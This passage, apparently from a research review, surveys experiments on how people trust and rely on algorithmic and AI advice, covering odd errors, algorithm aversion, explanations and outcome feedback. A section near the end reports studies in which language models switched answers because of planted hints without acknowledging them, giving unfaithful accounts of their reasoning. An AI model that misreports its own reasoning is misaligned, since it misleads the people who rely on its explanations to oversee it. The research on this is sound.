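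The researchers then made decision aids by reversing some of the correct answers. One was wrong only on the questions people found hardest, so its errors were human-like. Another was wrong only on the questions people found easiest, and a third was wrong at random. All three were equally accurate, either matching the majority of people (60% to 76%, depending on the task) or scoring 84%.

Another 596 people each worked with one aid. They answered 25 questions with feedback on their own accuracy and the aid's, then 25 without feedback, gaining or losing 10 cents on each. They answered each question once before seeing the aid's advice and once after. The comparison between the aid with human-like errors and the one that failed on easy questions supported all three of the researchers' hypotheses.

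| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| People see the aid with human-like errors as more useful, accurate and predictable | They rated it 0.4 points more useful and 0.6 points more predictable on five-point scales, and thought it 6 percentage points more accurate |
| People are more likely to take its advice when it contradicts them | They switched to its answer 43% of the time, compared with 26% for the other aid |
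| The aid that fails on easy questions has more influence overall | It raised agreement with its answers by about 14 percentage points, compared with 10 |

The last two results are consistent because the aid with human-like errors disagreed with people's first answers 26% of the time, while the aid that failed on easy questions disagreed 57% of the time. People took a smaller share of the second aid's opposing advice, but they received more than twice as much of it.

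The researchers made these aids by reversing some answers, so none of them had a method in any ordinary sense. The lower ratings therefore show that odd errors alone can make people think less of a machine. Randomly placed errors did much less harm. People rated the aid with random errors about as useful and accurate as the one with human-like errors, and significantly worse only on predictability.

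The gap between 43% and 26% is harder to interpret because the aids contradicted people on different questions. At the lower level of accuracy, the aid with human-like errors in effect gave the answer that most people gave, so anyone it contradicted was in the minority and may have been unsure. The other aid often contradicted people on questions they found easy, where they had good reason to keep their answers.

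In the researchers' statistical model, people who disagreed with an aid that made human-like errors switched to its answer about 47% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. For the aid that failed on easy questions, the figures were 36% and 12%. People under-relied more on the aid with the odd errors but over-relied on it much less. Their final answers were slightly more accurate with it, although that difference was only borderline significant.

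### Failing where people succeed

An odd error can also lower trust on later tasks. Madhavan and colleagues gave people an automated aid for detecting targets. When the aid missed targets that were easy to see, people trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help. They performed worse overall than people whose aid failed only on difficult trials.

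Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, suggest that people judge a machine's ability as they would a person's. A person who fails an easy task will probably fail a harder one, so people take a machine's failure on an easy task as strong evidence that it is bad at everything. In their field experiment with an AI that gives parenting advice, people trusted the AI less when its answers were less like those a person would give, even though the answers were no less informative. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, and keep expecting this after seeing evidence against it.

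This habit misleads people about machines with unfamiliar methods, whose difficulties often lie elsewhere. But the reaction is partly reasonable, because a system that has failed unexpectedly in one place may well have other such weaknesses, as KataGo did.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker effect. In the experiment, 577 American adults saw an AI tool turn written instructions into ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on each of a set of new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it produced the right result. The rules made it in their interest to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

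Bids for the tool averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen it fail on easy diagrams bid 23 cents, and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid 25. That difference was not significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a penalty about as large as that for two extra errors. Failures on easy diagrams slightly lowered people's questionnaire ratings of how well AI performs for them. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less for a tool that had failed on all the easy diagrams.

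Anthis and colleagues think the pattern of errors may have been too easy to learn. All the errors fell at one end of the range of difficulty, so participants could see what the tool was good for. Anthis and colleagues compare the tool to a calculator, which is nothing like a person but which people rely on without hesitation because they know what it can do. If so, people can accept strange errors when they know where to expect them. This would also explain why people in the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues rated the aid with human-like errors as the most predictable, since they could anticipate its mistakes from their own sense of which questions were hard. Anthis and colleagues have proposed testing the idea directly by varying how easy the pattern is to learn.

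### The machine label

People may also react to the mere fact that advice comes from a machine. The best-known evidence is *Algorithm aversion* (2015) by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. In one task, participants predicted business students' performance from information in their applications. They then chose whether to tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, often their own. Only some had watched the model make forecasts before choosing.

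Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, although it was more accurate than the human forecasters. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that this happened even when people had seen the model outperform a person. They had also seen its errors, and they lost confidence in it faster than in a human who made the same mistake. People may hold machines to a higher standard. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes a "perfect automation" schema, an expectation that machines will never make mistakes, which makes each mistake more damaging to trust.

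Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). They asked people to make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice. Some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants relied on the advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm. Because only the label differed, the experiment isolates its effect.

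The two results are compatible. Participants in the algorithm appreciation experiments generally did not see the algorithm make mistakes, and they could move partway towards its advice. Those in the aversion experiments had to accept or reject the model's forecasts as a whole, and the aversion appeared mainly after they had seen it err. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Logg and colleagues found that appreciation weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. They also found that experienced national security professionals gave less weight to algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made the professionals less accurate.

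Trust also depends on the kind of task. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, such as recommending a date, than for those that seemed objective, such as analysing data. Keswani and colleagues found a similar division between moral and technical decisions in their survey, but they compared two kinds of machine and included no human advisers.

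Reviews do not show a general dislike of machines. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues describe the literature as mixed, with more studies finding aversion than appreciation and results varying by task. Burton, Stein and Jensen's systematic review (2020) lists several causes of aversion, including false expectations, lack of control over the decision and a poor fit between the aid and the way people think. That fit is close to what Westin calls strategic conformance, but the review treats it as one influence among several.

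Recent experiments with AI advisers also suggest that the label alone often makes little difference. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people revising forecasts gave a weight of 0.41 to advice from a personal AI and 0.44 to advice from a human expert. Beliefs about an adviser's quality can matter much more. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, the average shift toward the advice was 32% when the adviser's description suggested poor advice and 48% when it suggested good advice. The word "algorithm" may likewise raise or lower trust depending on whether people think algorithms are good at the task.

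The label test had five air traffic controllers, too few to show whether professionals react as the public does. Logg and colleagues' result suggests they may not.

### The feeling of understanding

People also trust a source more if they feel they understand it. In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah, Mullainathan and Kleinberg (2019) studied predictions of which jokes someone would find funny, a task that should favour people. Strangers, friends and family members saw how the person had rated a few jokes and predicted their ratings of other jokes. A simple algorithm made the same predictions from patterns in other people's ratings. It was more accurate than all three groups, but people still preferred recommendations from a human.

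This was partly because people thought a human's way of choosing jokes was easier to understand. They could imagine a friend thinking that someone who liked one silly pun would like another. The algorithm relied on the fact that people with similar ratings tend to agree, which doesn't explain why a joke is funny. This is a good example of an unfamiliar method reducing trust, but the algorithm was also labeled as a machine, so the comparison with a human recommender changes several things at once.

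The feeling of understanding can also be an illusion. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, asked people to rate how well they understood the way a doctor, or an algorithm, decides whether a mole may be cancerous, then to explain the process and rate their understanding again. Ratings fell more for the doctor than for the algorithm, because people had assumed they knew how a doctor thinks and found they could not explain it.

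In further experiments, people believed they understood a doctor's decisions better than an algorithm's, and this belief made them less willing to use the algorithm. They could explain neither method, but only the algorithm's felt opaque to them. This weakens the claim that people reject machines because a machine's method is less familiar than a doctor's, since a patient who has never studied dermatology would not use or recognise the dermatologist's method either.

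Yaniv's experiments with human advisers suggest a similar explanation for why people discount advice in general. People can recall the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's, so their own seems better supported. People who know more can recall more reasons, which would explain why the more knowledgeable students gave advice less weight. An unfamiliar machine may be an extreme case, because users cannot even guess its reasons. If so, they would respond in much the same way to a human adviser who gave no explanation and whose reasons were just as hard to guess.

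An unfamiliar method may reduce trust because it feels hard to understand, so felt understanding is not a competing explanation in the way that disagreement and odd errors are. But the feeling can change while the method stays the same. In both the joke and the mole experiments, a short account of how the algorithm worked made people more willing to use it. An experiment on method therefore has to measure how well people feel they understand each system. Otherwise, it will be unclear whether they objected to the process or just found its description confusing.

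### An experiment that would isolate the method

To test whether the method itself reduces trust, a researcher would need to show everyone the same answers under the same machine label and vary only the method that produced them. In the age-judging task, for example, two programs could estimate whether someone in a photograph is over 21. One compares features that people would mention, such as wrinkles and hair, and the other uses statistical patterns in the image that nobody would think of. The researcher runs both on several thousand photographs and keeps 100 on which they gave identical answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. The researcher can then truthfully tell participants that either program produced the answers.

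The experiment could run as follows:

1. Participants read that a computer program will advise them and that it is right in 80% of these cases. Each reads one of the two accounts of how it works, and a third group reads no account.
2. They judge 50 photographs with feedback, so that everyone sees the same successes and the same errors.
3. They judge the other 50 for money, giving an answer before and after the advice, with no feedback.
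4. They rate how far they trust the program and how well they understand it, and predict which new photographs it will get wrong.

The two accounts would have to be equally long and easy to read, which the researcher could check beforehand with other people. Any difference in reliance between the groups that read them would then be due to the method. Comparing these groups with the group that read no account would show how much opacity reduces reliance. Measuring reliance on right and wrong advice separately would show whether an unfamiliar method makes people more careful about which advice they follow or only more reluctant to follow any.

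The predictions matter because people might reasonably expect an unfamiliar method to fail on new kinds of photograph. The researcher could add some, such as photographs taken in poor light, and see whether the gap widens. If people rely on both programs equally for ordinary photographs and avoid the unfamiliar one only in poor light, they doubt that its record on ordinary photographs will hold in poor light, and don't object to the method itself.

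The experiment would also need many people. If each person made one decision and about half accepted the advice, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points would take roughly 1,600 people in each group. (A common rule of thumb is 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d², where p is the acceptance rate and d the difference, so 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = 1,600.) Having each person make many decisions would reduce that number.

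No study described so far has this design, though several have parts of it. Logg and colleagues kept the answers the same and changed the label. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues kept accuracy and label the same and changed the errors. Keswani and colleagues kept accuracy and label the same and changed the method, but their systems were imaginary and gave no answers. MUFASA used professional controllers and one label for all its advice, but the solutions differed and the controllers learned nothing about how the system had supposedly found them.

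*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in structure to the missing experiment. It asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension among eleven investment products. Each then saw either a cautious or an aggressive portfolio recommended by an AI system, and could revise their own. Half of those who saw each portfolio also read a short paragraph explaining its logic. The difference between the two groups' final choices was about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations, and the paragraph had no detectable effect. Since the portfolio, its quality and the AI label were the same with and without the paragraph, the experiment fairly tested the effect of giving reasons. It did not test the effect of the method, because nobody read about a different way of arriving at the same portfolio. Adding a group that did would come close to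 testing this, provided a second system had really produced the portfolio in the way described.

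## Do explanations raise trust in unfamiliar methods, and is the added trust deserved?

The explanation in Choi and colleagues' pension experiment made no detectable difference. Designers still tend to respond to distrust by offering an explanation, and in several other experiments explanations did raise trust. Whether the added trust was deserved depended on what the explanation showed and whether it was true.

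### Method, justification and alternatives

Suppose two aircraft are on crossing paths. An air traffic controller would turn one behind the other, but a program advises turning both slightly. Its designers could explain that it compared thousands of combinations of turns and chose the one that added the least distance. The controller would then know what the program optimises and what it leaves out, such as her workload. That would help her guess where it will give bad advice, but she still wouldn't know whether this advice is safe.

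They could instead justify the solution by telling her that the aircraft will pass six miles apart and fly one extra mile in total. She can compare those figures with her own standards without understanding the program. But she would learn little about the next conflict from a justification, and this one would be true even if the program had picked the turns at random.

Explanations could also show a controller the alternatives, as the Solution Space Diagram does by colouring the headings that lead to a conflict. A controller who already has a plan mostly wants to know what is wrong with it, and the diagram lets her check. If she finds no problem, she may keep her plan. Most experiments would record that as a rejection of the machine's advice, even though she used the display well.

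### Pilots who trusted more and checked less

In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested a NASA program that recommends where to land when an aircraft cannot reach its destination. Twelve airline pilots, all but one with more than 10,000 hours of experience, acted as ground operators. In each of six scenarios, they had to find airports for six aircraft under time pressure.

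At the lowest level of transparency, pilots saw the recommended airport and runway, the type of approach and the distance. The middle level added the estimated chance of landing on the first attempt, such as 55%. The highest level also gave reasons for the estimate, covering the route, the approach and the landing. These additions mostly justified the solution. At every level, pilots could look up the weather reports and charts behind the recommendation.

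Trust, measured with a seven-item questionnaire, was lowest without the estimate and highest with the reasons. Pilots looked up the underlying information for more than 60% of recommendations without an estimate, but for only 28% to 44% with one. When the program had found a low-risk airport, the share of cases in which they explored other options fell from 74% to 38%. When even the best airport was risky, they explored other options about three-quarters of the time, with or without the estimate. They apparently used the estimate to decide which aircraft needed their attention, which is sensible if the estimate is right.

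Once pilots had the estimate, the reasons made almost no further difference to their checking. At least one pilot also seems to have learned little about the method from the reasons, since the improvement that pilot suggested was a way of choosing airports that the program effectively already used.

The paper's abstract states that agreement with the program also rose with transparency, but the effect was not statistically significant. Pilots followed most recommendations at every level. The program always recommended the airport that was best by its own calculation, so pilots had no bad recommendation to catch, and the experiment cannot show whether they were right to check less. The experiment is also a mild test of unfamiliarity, because the program weighed distance, weather, wind and runway length, which any pilot would consider.

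### When the person knows something the machine does not

An experiment on hiring decisions did include cases where people had good reason to overrule the machine. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people recruited online to predict whether a company would hire each of 40 candidates. Participants made a prediction, saw a language model's recommendation, and then made a final prediction, which earned them 7.5 cents if it was correct.

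For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which had the largest weight in the formula that determined the right answers. The researchers told participants the AI did not have this rating. They designed the task so that the AI was more accurate than people who lacked the third rating and less accurate than people who had it.

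One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. Another watched a brief version of its reasoning appear word by word, and a third watched a longer version with three lines of reasoning that led to the same recommendation.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, participant knew more | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
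| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

For the first 20 candidates, agreeing more with the AI made participants slightly more accurate. For the other 20, participants had become better judges than the AI and should have overruled it more often. They did, but the increase was smaller among those who had seen its reasoning. The reasoning therefore raised agreement more for these candidates than for the first 20.

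Accuracy still improved in every group once people had the third rating, but it improved less in the groups that saw reasoning. This may be partly because reasoning had already made them a little more accurate in the first half. The effect on behaviour was also small, with agreement rising from 77.3% to 81.7%, or less than one extra agreement in 20 decisions. The longer reasoning was barely more persuasive than the brief version, so a single plausible argument seems to have been enough.

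The experiment used plain-language reasoning about familiar ratings, so it did not test an unfamiliar method. But it shows a risk for anyone who would have solved a problem differently. For example, a controller may disagree with a program because she knows that a particular pilot responds slowly. If an explanation of the program's logic persuades her to drop her objection, the program's answer still doesn't account for the pilot's slow responses.

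### Controllers who preferred less explanation

Air traffic controllers responded to explanation differently from the pilots. MAHALO found no main effect of transparency, and the ARTIMATION project found no difference in trust. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, describes ARTIMATION's trial with 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. Participants received advice from a program that evolves solutions, like Guckert and colleagues' delivery planner. It scored each candidate solution on any remaining conflict, the length of the routes and the number of instructions a controller would have to give.

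Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the program's solution for up to a minute, and then drew the solution they would use. They saw the program's solutions on three displays:

- The "black box" showed the new routes, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- The heat map added the routes the program had tried, with safe areas in green and conflicts in red.
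- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, together with a less efficient alternative and what to do if the controller delayed.

Average confidence was near the middle of a five-point scale with all three displays. Overall, participants understood the solution better with the black box than with the storyboard. All 11 experts said they preferred the black box, mainly because it was straightforward and let them decide faster. Six of the ten students also chose it for future use.

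The name "black box" is a little misleading, because that display already justified the solution by giving the separation, which is the information a controller needs to judge whether a turn is safe. Experts apparently had little use for more detail when they had seconds to act. The result is weaker evidence about displays that give no such information. The participants also had little training with the two unfamiliar displays.

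The explanations also did not address one of the experts' main objections. The program tended to move few aircraft, whereas experienced controllers often spread the changes so that no single flight bears the whole delay. The program's score penalized every extra instruction, which would explain the difference, but the experts said they were unsure what the program took into account. A sentence about the score might have helped them more than a map of everything the program had tried.

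Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) draw on both projects in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*. They recommend more transparency when the human and the system approach a problem differently, but mainly for tasks without time pressure, such as planning. In urgent cases, they think it is enough to show the separation the advice aims for. This fits what controllers told the researchers, although neither project tested adjusting transparency in this way.

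### Unusual treatments for sepsis

Intensive-care doctors have faced advice that departed much further from normal practice. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat the fall in blood pressure with fluids through a drip and drugs called vasopressors. Guidelines generally call for fluids first. A program called the AI Clinician learned from past patients' records instead of following guidelines. It sorts each patient into one of 750 states, then picks from 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses the one with the best estimated chance of survival.

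In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) chose four patients for whom the program's advice differed from what doctors had most often done. They asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to treat these patients while thinking aloud. Each clinician treated one patient without AI, one with a plain recommendation, and one with a recommendation and a chart of the measurements that had placed the patient in that state. For the fourth patient, they saw five possible treatments, with the program's score for each and how often doctors had used it.

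Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it showed the chart of measurements than when it gave only a recommendation, and said the chart raised their confidence more. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time whichever version they saw. When they saw no recommendation, they chose that treatment 33% of the time, a difference of two decisions in 24. The plain recommendation always came before the explained ones, so the better ratings could partly reflect growing familiarity with the tool.

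Simple counts of acceptance left out much of what the clinicians did. Half of them adapted the advice, for example by accepting the drug but not the dose, or by giving fluids first and keeping the vasopressor in reserve. Seven ignored it throughout, and only two accepted some part of it every time.

Eight clinicians said they expected the AI to follow the guidelines. One who saw a recommendation to start vasopressors reported "rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI". That reaction was not necessarily right, since some evidence favours giving vasopressors early and nobody knew the best treatment for these patients.

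Explanations sometimes lowered trust. One doctor had assumed that the advice depended on pressure in a central vein, and learned from the chart that it depended partly on urea in the blood. Another could not see why low urea should lead to fluids rather than vasopressors, and rejected the advice. The chart could not have answered that question, because the researchers had made it with a second program trained to predict which state a patient belonged to. It showed why the AI had grouped the patient with certain others, but not why it recommended a particular treatment for that group.

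A larger experiment also found that explanation had little effect on treatment. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe doses for 16 patients each, with advice from the same kind of program. Doctors who saw a plain recommendation gave fluid doses that differed from those of doctors with no advice by an average of 90 millilitres an hour. The difference was 85 when the recommendation came with a list of the most important factors. Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice.

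Several doctors complained that the listed factors made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues see a paradox here. A machine may be valuable because it finds patterns that doctors do not see, but an explanation based on those patterns is unlikely to persuade a doctor who judges it by what she already knows. If so, an accurate explanation will be less persuasive when the machine's method differs more from the user's.

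Poor AI advice may still be useful. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical-care doctors six difficult cases in which an AI's advice was often poor. Always following its recommendations would have produced the best treatment in 31.8% of decisions. Doctors who saw plain recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 42.9% for those given less prescriptive advice. The researchers think a definite recommendation prompted doctors to reconsider their own assessment, so poor advice may have helped because doctors questioned it.

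### Reasons that overlap with the doctor's own

Some designers avoid the problem of unfamiliar reasons by building a system that uses familiar ones. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a program built to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The program looks for features that dermatologists already use, such as black dots near the edge, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It then names the features and outlines them on the image. The explanation therefore describes the last step of the method accurately, but it doesn't show how the network recognises each feature.

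The program was about as accurate as an ordinary network (81%, compared with 80%), so using familiar features did not visibly reduce accuracy in this test. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that it could do so elsewhere, because it keeps the program from using patterns that people do not notice.

In the main experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first on their own, then with the program's diagnosis, and finally with its explanations as well. Explanations raised trust by 17.5% over the diagnosis alone. The diagnosis raised clinicians' accuracy, averaged over melanomas and moles, from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations raised it to 73.2%, a further rise that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians also agreed with the program slightly more often when they saw explanations. When the program was wrong, their agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, but that difference was not significant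 either. On this evidence, the explanations increased trust much more than they improved decisions.

Clinicians had marked the features that mattered to them in the first stage, so the researchers could compare each clinician's reasons with the program's. They included only cases where both had made the same diagnosis, which separates agreement on reasons from agreement on the answer. Trust rose only slightly with the overlap in reasons, with a correlation of 0.087. The correlation was 0.23 when both had diagnosed melanoma and −0.1 when both had diagnosed a mole. For moles, the program's most common explanation was that the mole merely looked like a melanoma. One expert had used this label heavily in the training data, and many participants thought it was wrong.

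Agreement on the diagnosis mattered far more than the overlap. Clinicians rated their trust at 7.55 out of 10 on average when they agreed with the program and 4.8 when they disagreed. This fits the general evidence on advice, which shows that people react strongly to a different answer but only weakly to different reasons for the same answer. The overlap result is also only a correlation. Clear-cut images, for instance, could raise both overlap and trust.

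A later experiment was more favourable to explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with an AI system that gave explanations than with a standard one. Results vary as much in other medical studies. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, which found that clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations raised clinicians' trust, while confusing or badly matched ones had no effect or lowered it.

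### Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

An explanation can expose a wrong answer only if explanations tend to be less convincing when the answer is wrong. Suppose a program is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its explanations look convincing for 72 of the 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. A convincing explanation then raises the chance that an answer is right from 80% to 82%, which justifies almost no extra trust. If only 6 of the wrong answers had convincing explanations, the chance would rise to 92%.

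Some experiments found that explanations led people to rely on AI more even when it was wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so each had room to correct the other. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations in that study made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with no detectable gain overall. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), explanations improved people's understanding of the system and their trust in it, which the researchers think partly explains why people over-relied on it more.

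Other experiments found the opposite: explanations could reduce over-reliance on AI when they made its answers easier to check. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Their over-reliance varied with the difficulty of the maze and of the explanation, and with the money at stake.

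This could reconcile the two sets of results. For example, if an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong and a mistake costs 10 cents, a check that catches every mistake is worth 2 cents of effort. A route drawn through a maze is quick to trace, so it may bring the effort of checking below 2 cents. But if an explanation mainly persuades people that the chance of error is 5%, the check seems worth only half a cent and they will skip it. The displayed reasoning about job candidates may have persuaded people not to check, since it was easy to believe and slow to verify.

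References to sources can help people judge an AI's answer, but they can also raise trust that the answer doesn't deserve. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which access to sources helped people spot incorrect answers, and others in which citations raised trust even though they gave the answer little support. In *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that matched each claim in an AI's answer to evidence from research papers lowered people's trust in the AI but did not significantly change how much they relied on it, perhaps because they had little time to edit its answers.

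Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer, an approach that *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested. This may reduce over-reliance but takes more effort, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*.

Professionals can also catch bad advice without using the explanation. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, all with four kinds of explanation. The doctors said they would stop a machine from carrying out 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

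In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 of the doctors looked. The doctors looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, but almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The sample was too small to rule out a modest increase in attention to the explanations. The unsafe doses were extreme, so the doctors could probably tell from the number alone that something was wrong. They might have needed the explanations more for a subtler error. No group worked without explanations, so the experiment cannot show what difference the explanations made.

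### Does the stated reasoning match the real process?

An explanation that people find clear and convincing may still misdescribe how the system reached its answer. Researchers test for this by changing something and checking whether the answer and the explanation respond as they should. For images, Chanda and colleagues scrambled the pixels in the regions that a heat map marked as important. If the map is faithful, this should change the program's output.

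For language models, a common test uses a planted hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes one version:

1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a different option, which they choose at random.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the professor's answer.
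4. They check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

A model that switches without acknowledging the hint seems to have left out the real reason for its answer.

*Lie to Me* (2026) applied a test of this kind to 12 models. Hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, had a rate of 74.8%, and the company's later DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest, 89.9%. Newer models may be improving, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The rates also depend on how researchers judge whether a model acknowledged a hint. One model's rate was 81.0% when another language model read its reasoning and 71.9% under a different procedure.

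These percentages don't directly measure the share of honest explanations. The 2025 paper argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a pupil who sees a classmate's answer might recheck her own sum, find a mistake and describe the correction truthfully without mentioning the classmate. The paper also points out that a model can mention a hint that did not influence its reasoning. And some models may switch to the hinted option by chance.

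The test is also easier than explaining an unfamiliar method. Training text contains many sentences that give ordinary reasons such as a professor's opinion, but a model may have no words for a method that nobody taught it. One model's explanation, for example, described carrying the 1 when the model had used a different method. A model's explanations could therefore acknowledge every hint and still give a false account of its arithmetic.

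Some designers deliberately produce human-sounding explanations. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) showed people three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for trapped explorers. All three made the same moves, chosen by a program that had learned a score for every possible action and took the highest-scoring one. One robot justified its moves in ordinary language, as a person thinking aloud might. Another only described its moves, and the third displayed the scores.

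The scores showed most directly how the program chose, but not why one action scored higher than another. People with and without a background in AI still had unwarranted faith in the scores, and those with the background were more prone to it. The spoken justification was easy to follow, but it presented the program as a person weighing the dangers ahead, when the program was looking up scores.

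An explanation that doesn't match how a program found its answer can be harmless or misleading, depending on what the reader uses it for. If an air traffic controller reads that two aircraft will pass six miles apart, she can check that against the radar, regardless of how the program chose the turn it recommends. But if she wrongly reads that the program reasons as she does, she will probably look for its mistakes in the wrong places.

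## Can experience of good results replace understanding of the method?

Someone who cannot follow a program's reasoning can still track how often it is right. In Lee and See's terms, their trust would then rest on performance rather than process. For example, a driver who doesn't know how a navigation app chooses its routes will still notice whether she arrives on time. A record of good results may increase trust more than an explanation would, but it doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

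### Outcomes against explanations

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) compared the two directly in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*. Across two online experiments, 1,511 participants estimated the chance that couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants saw each couple's ages and races, their ratings of each other on qualities such as attractiveness and sincerity, and a score for how similar their interests were. After judging twelve couples, two of them for practice, participants went through the same couples again. This time they could revise their estimates after seeing predictions from a program that was about 79% accurate on new data.

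Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw a bar chart, either of the factors that mattered most to the program in general or of those behind that particular prediction. Within each group, some people learned after every revised estimate whether the couple had wanted a second date. The table gives the effect of each addition in standard deviations, with the first experiment's result before the second's.

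| Added to the prediction | Increase in weight of advice | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | 0.30 and 0.27 | 0.16 and 0.05 |
| Chart of factors in general | 0.15 and 0.09 | 0.06 and 0.00 |
| Chart of factors in this case | 0.13 and 0.14 | 0.05 and −0.01 |

In both experiments, feedback clearly increased the weight people gave the program's advice. Only one of the four effects of explanation on weight was statistically significant, and that result depended on how the researchers treated small disagreements between person and program. Ahn and colleagues reasonably conclude that explanation is not the main driver of trust, but all four estimates were positive, so a modest benefit remains possible. The program also relied on factors anyone would consider when judging a date, so the experiments did not test whether charts can explain an unfamiliar method.

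Feedback improved people's accuracy much less than it increased their trust, and the improvement was significant only in the first experiment. To find out why, Ahn and colleagues examined how people used the advice. With feedback, people more often moved their estimates past the advice, in 21% of cases compared with 8% without feedback. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, gives the example of someone who first estimates 25%, sees the program predict 50%, and moves to 75%. People given feedback also moved their estimates away from the advice more often, in 7% of cases compared with 3%.

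Moving away from the advice made estimates worse, while moving toward it kept reducing errors, on average, until people had moved about twice as far as the program suggested. This may be partly because the researchers measured error as the distance between the estimate and what happened, which rewards exaggeration. If a couple really has a 70% chance of a second date, someone who answers 70% will be off by 42 points on average, while someone who answers 100% will be off by only 30.

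The experiments tested the program at only one level of accuracy. They show that people trust a fairly good program more after seeing its results, but not whether feedback would have put people off a bad one.

People may also learn from results more slowly than they should. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI whose accuracy differed between grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. As they saw results, they adjusted their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rules of probability would justify. For example, if a run of right answers justified raising an estimate from 60% to 70%, they would raise it to about 65%.

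People also carried their estimates from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with one 3 to 4 points higher. This fits Dreyfuss and Raux's suggestion that people judge a machine's abilities as they would a person's.

### Planners who had used a system for years

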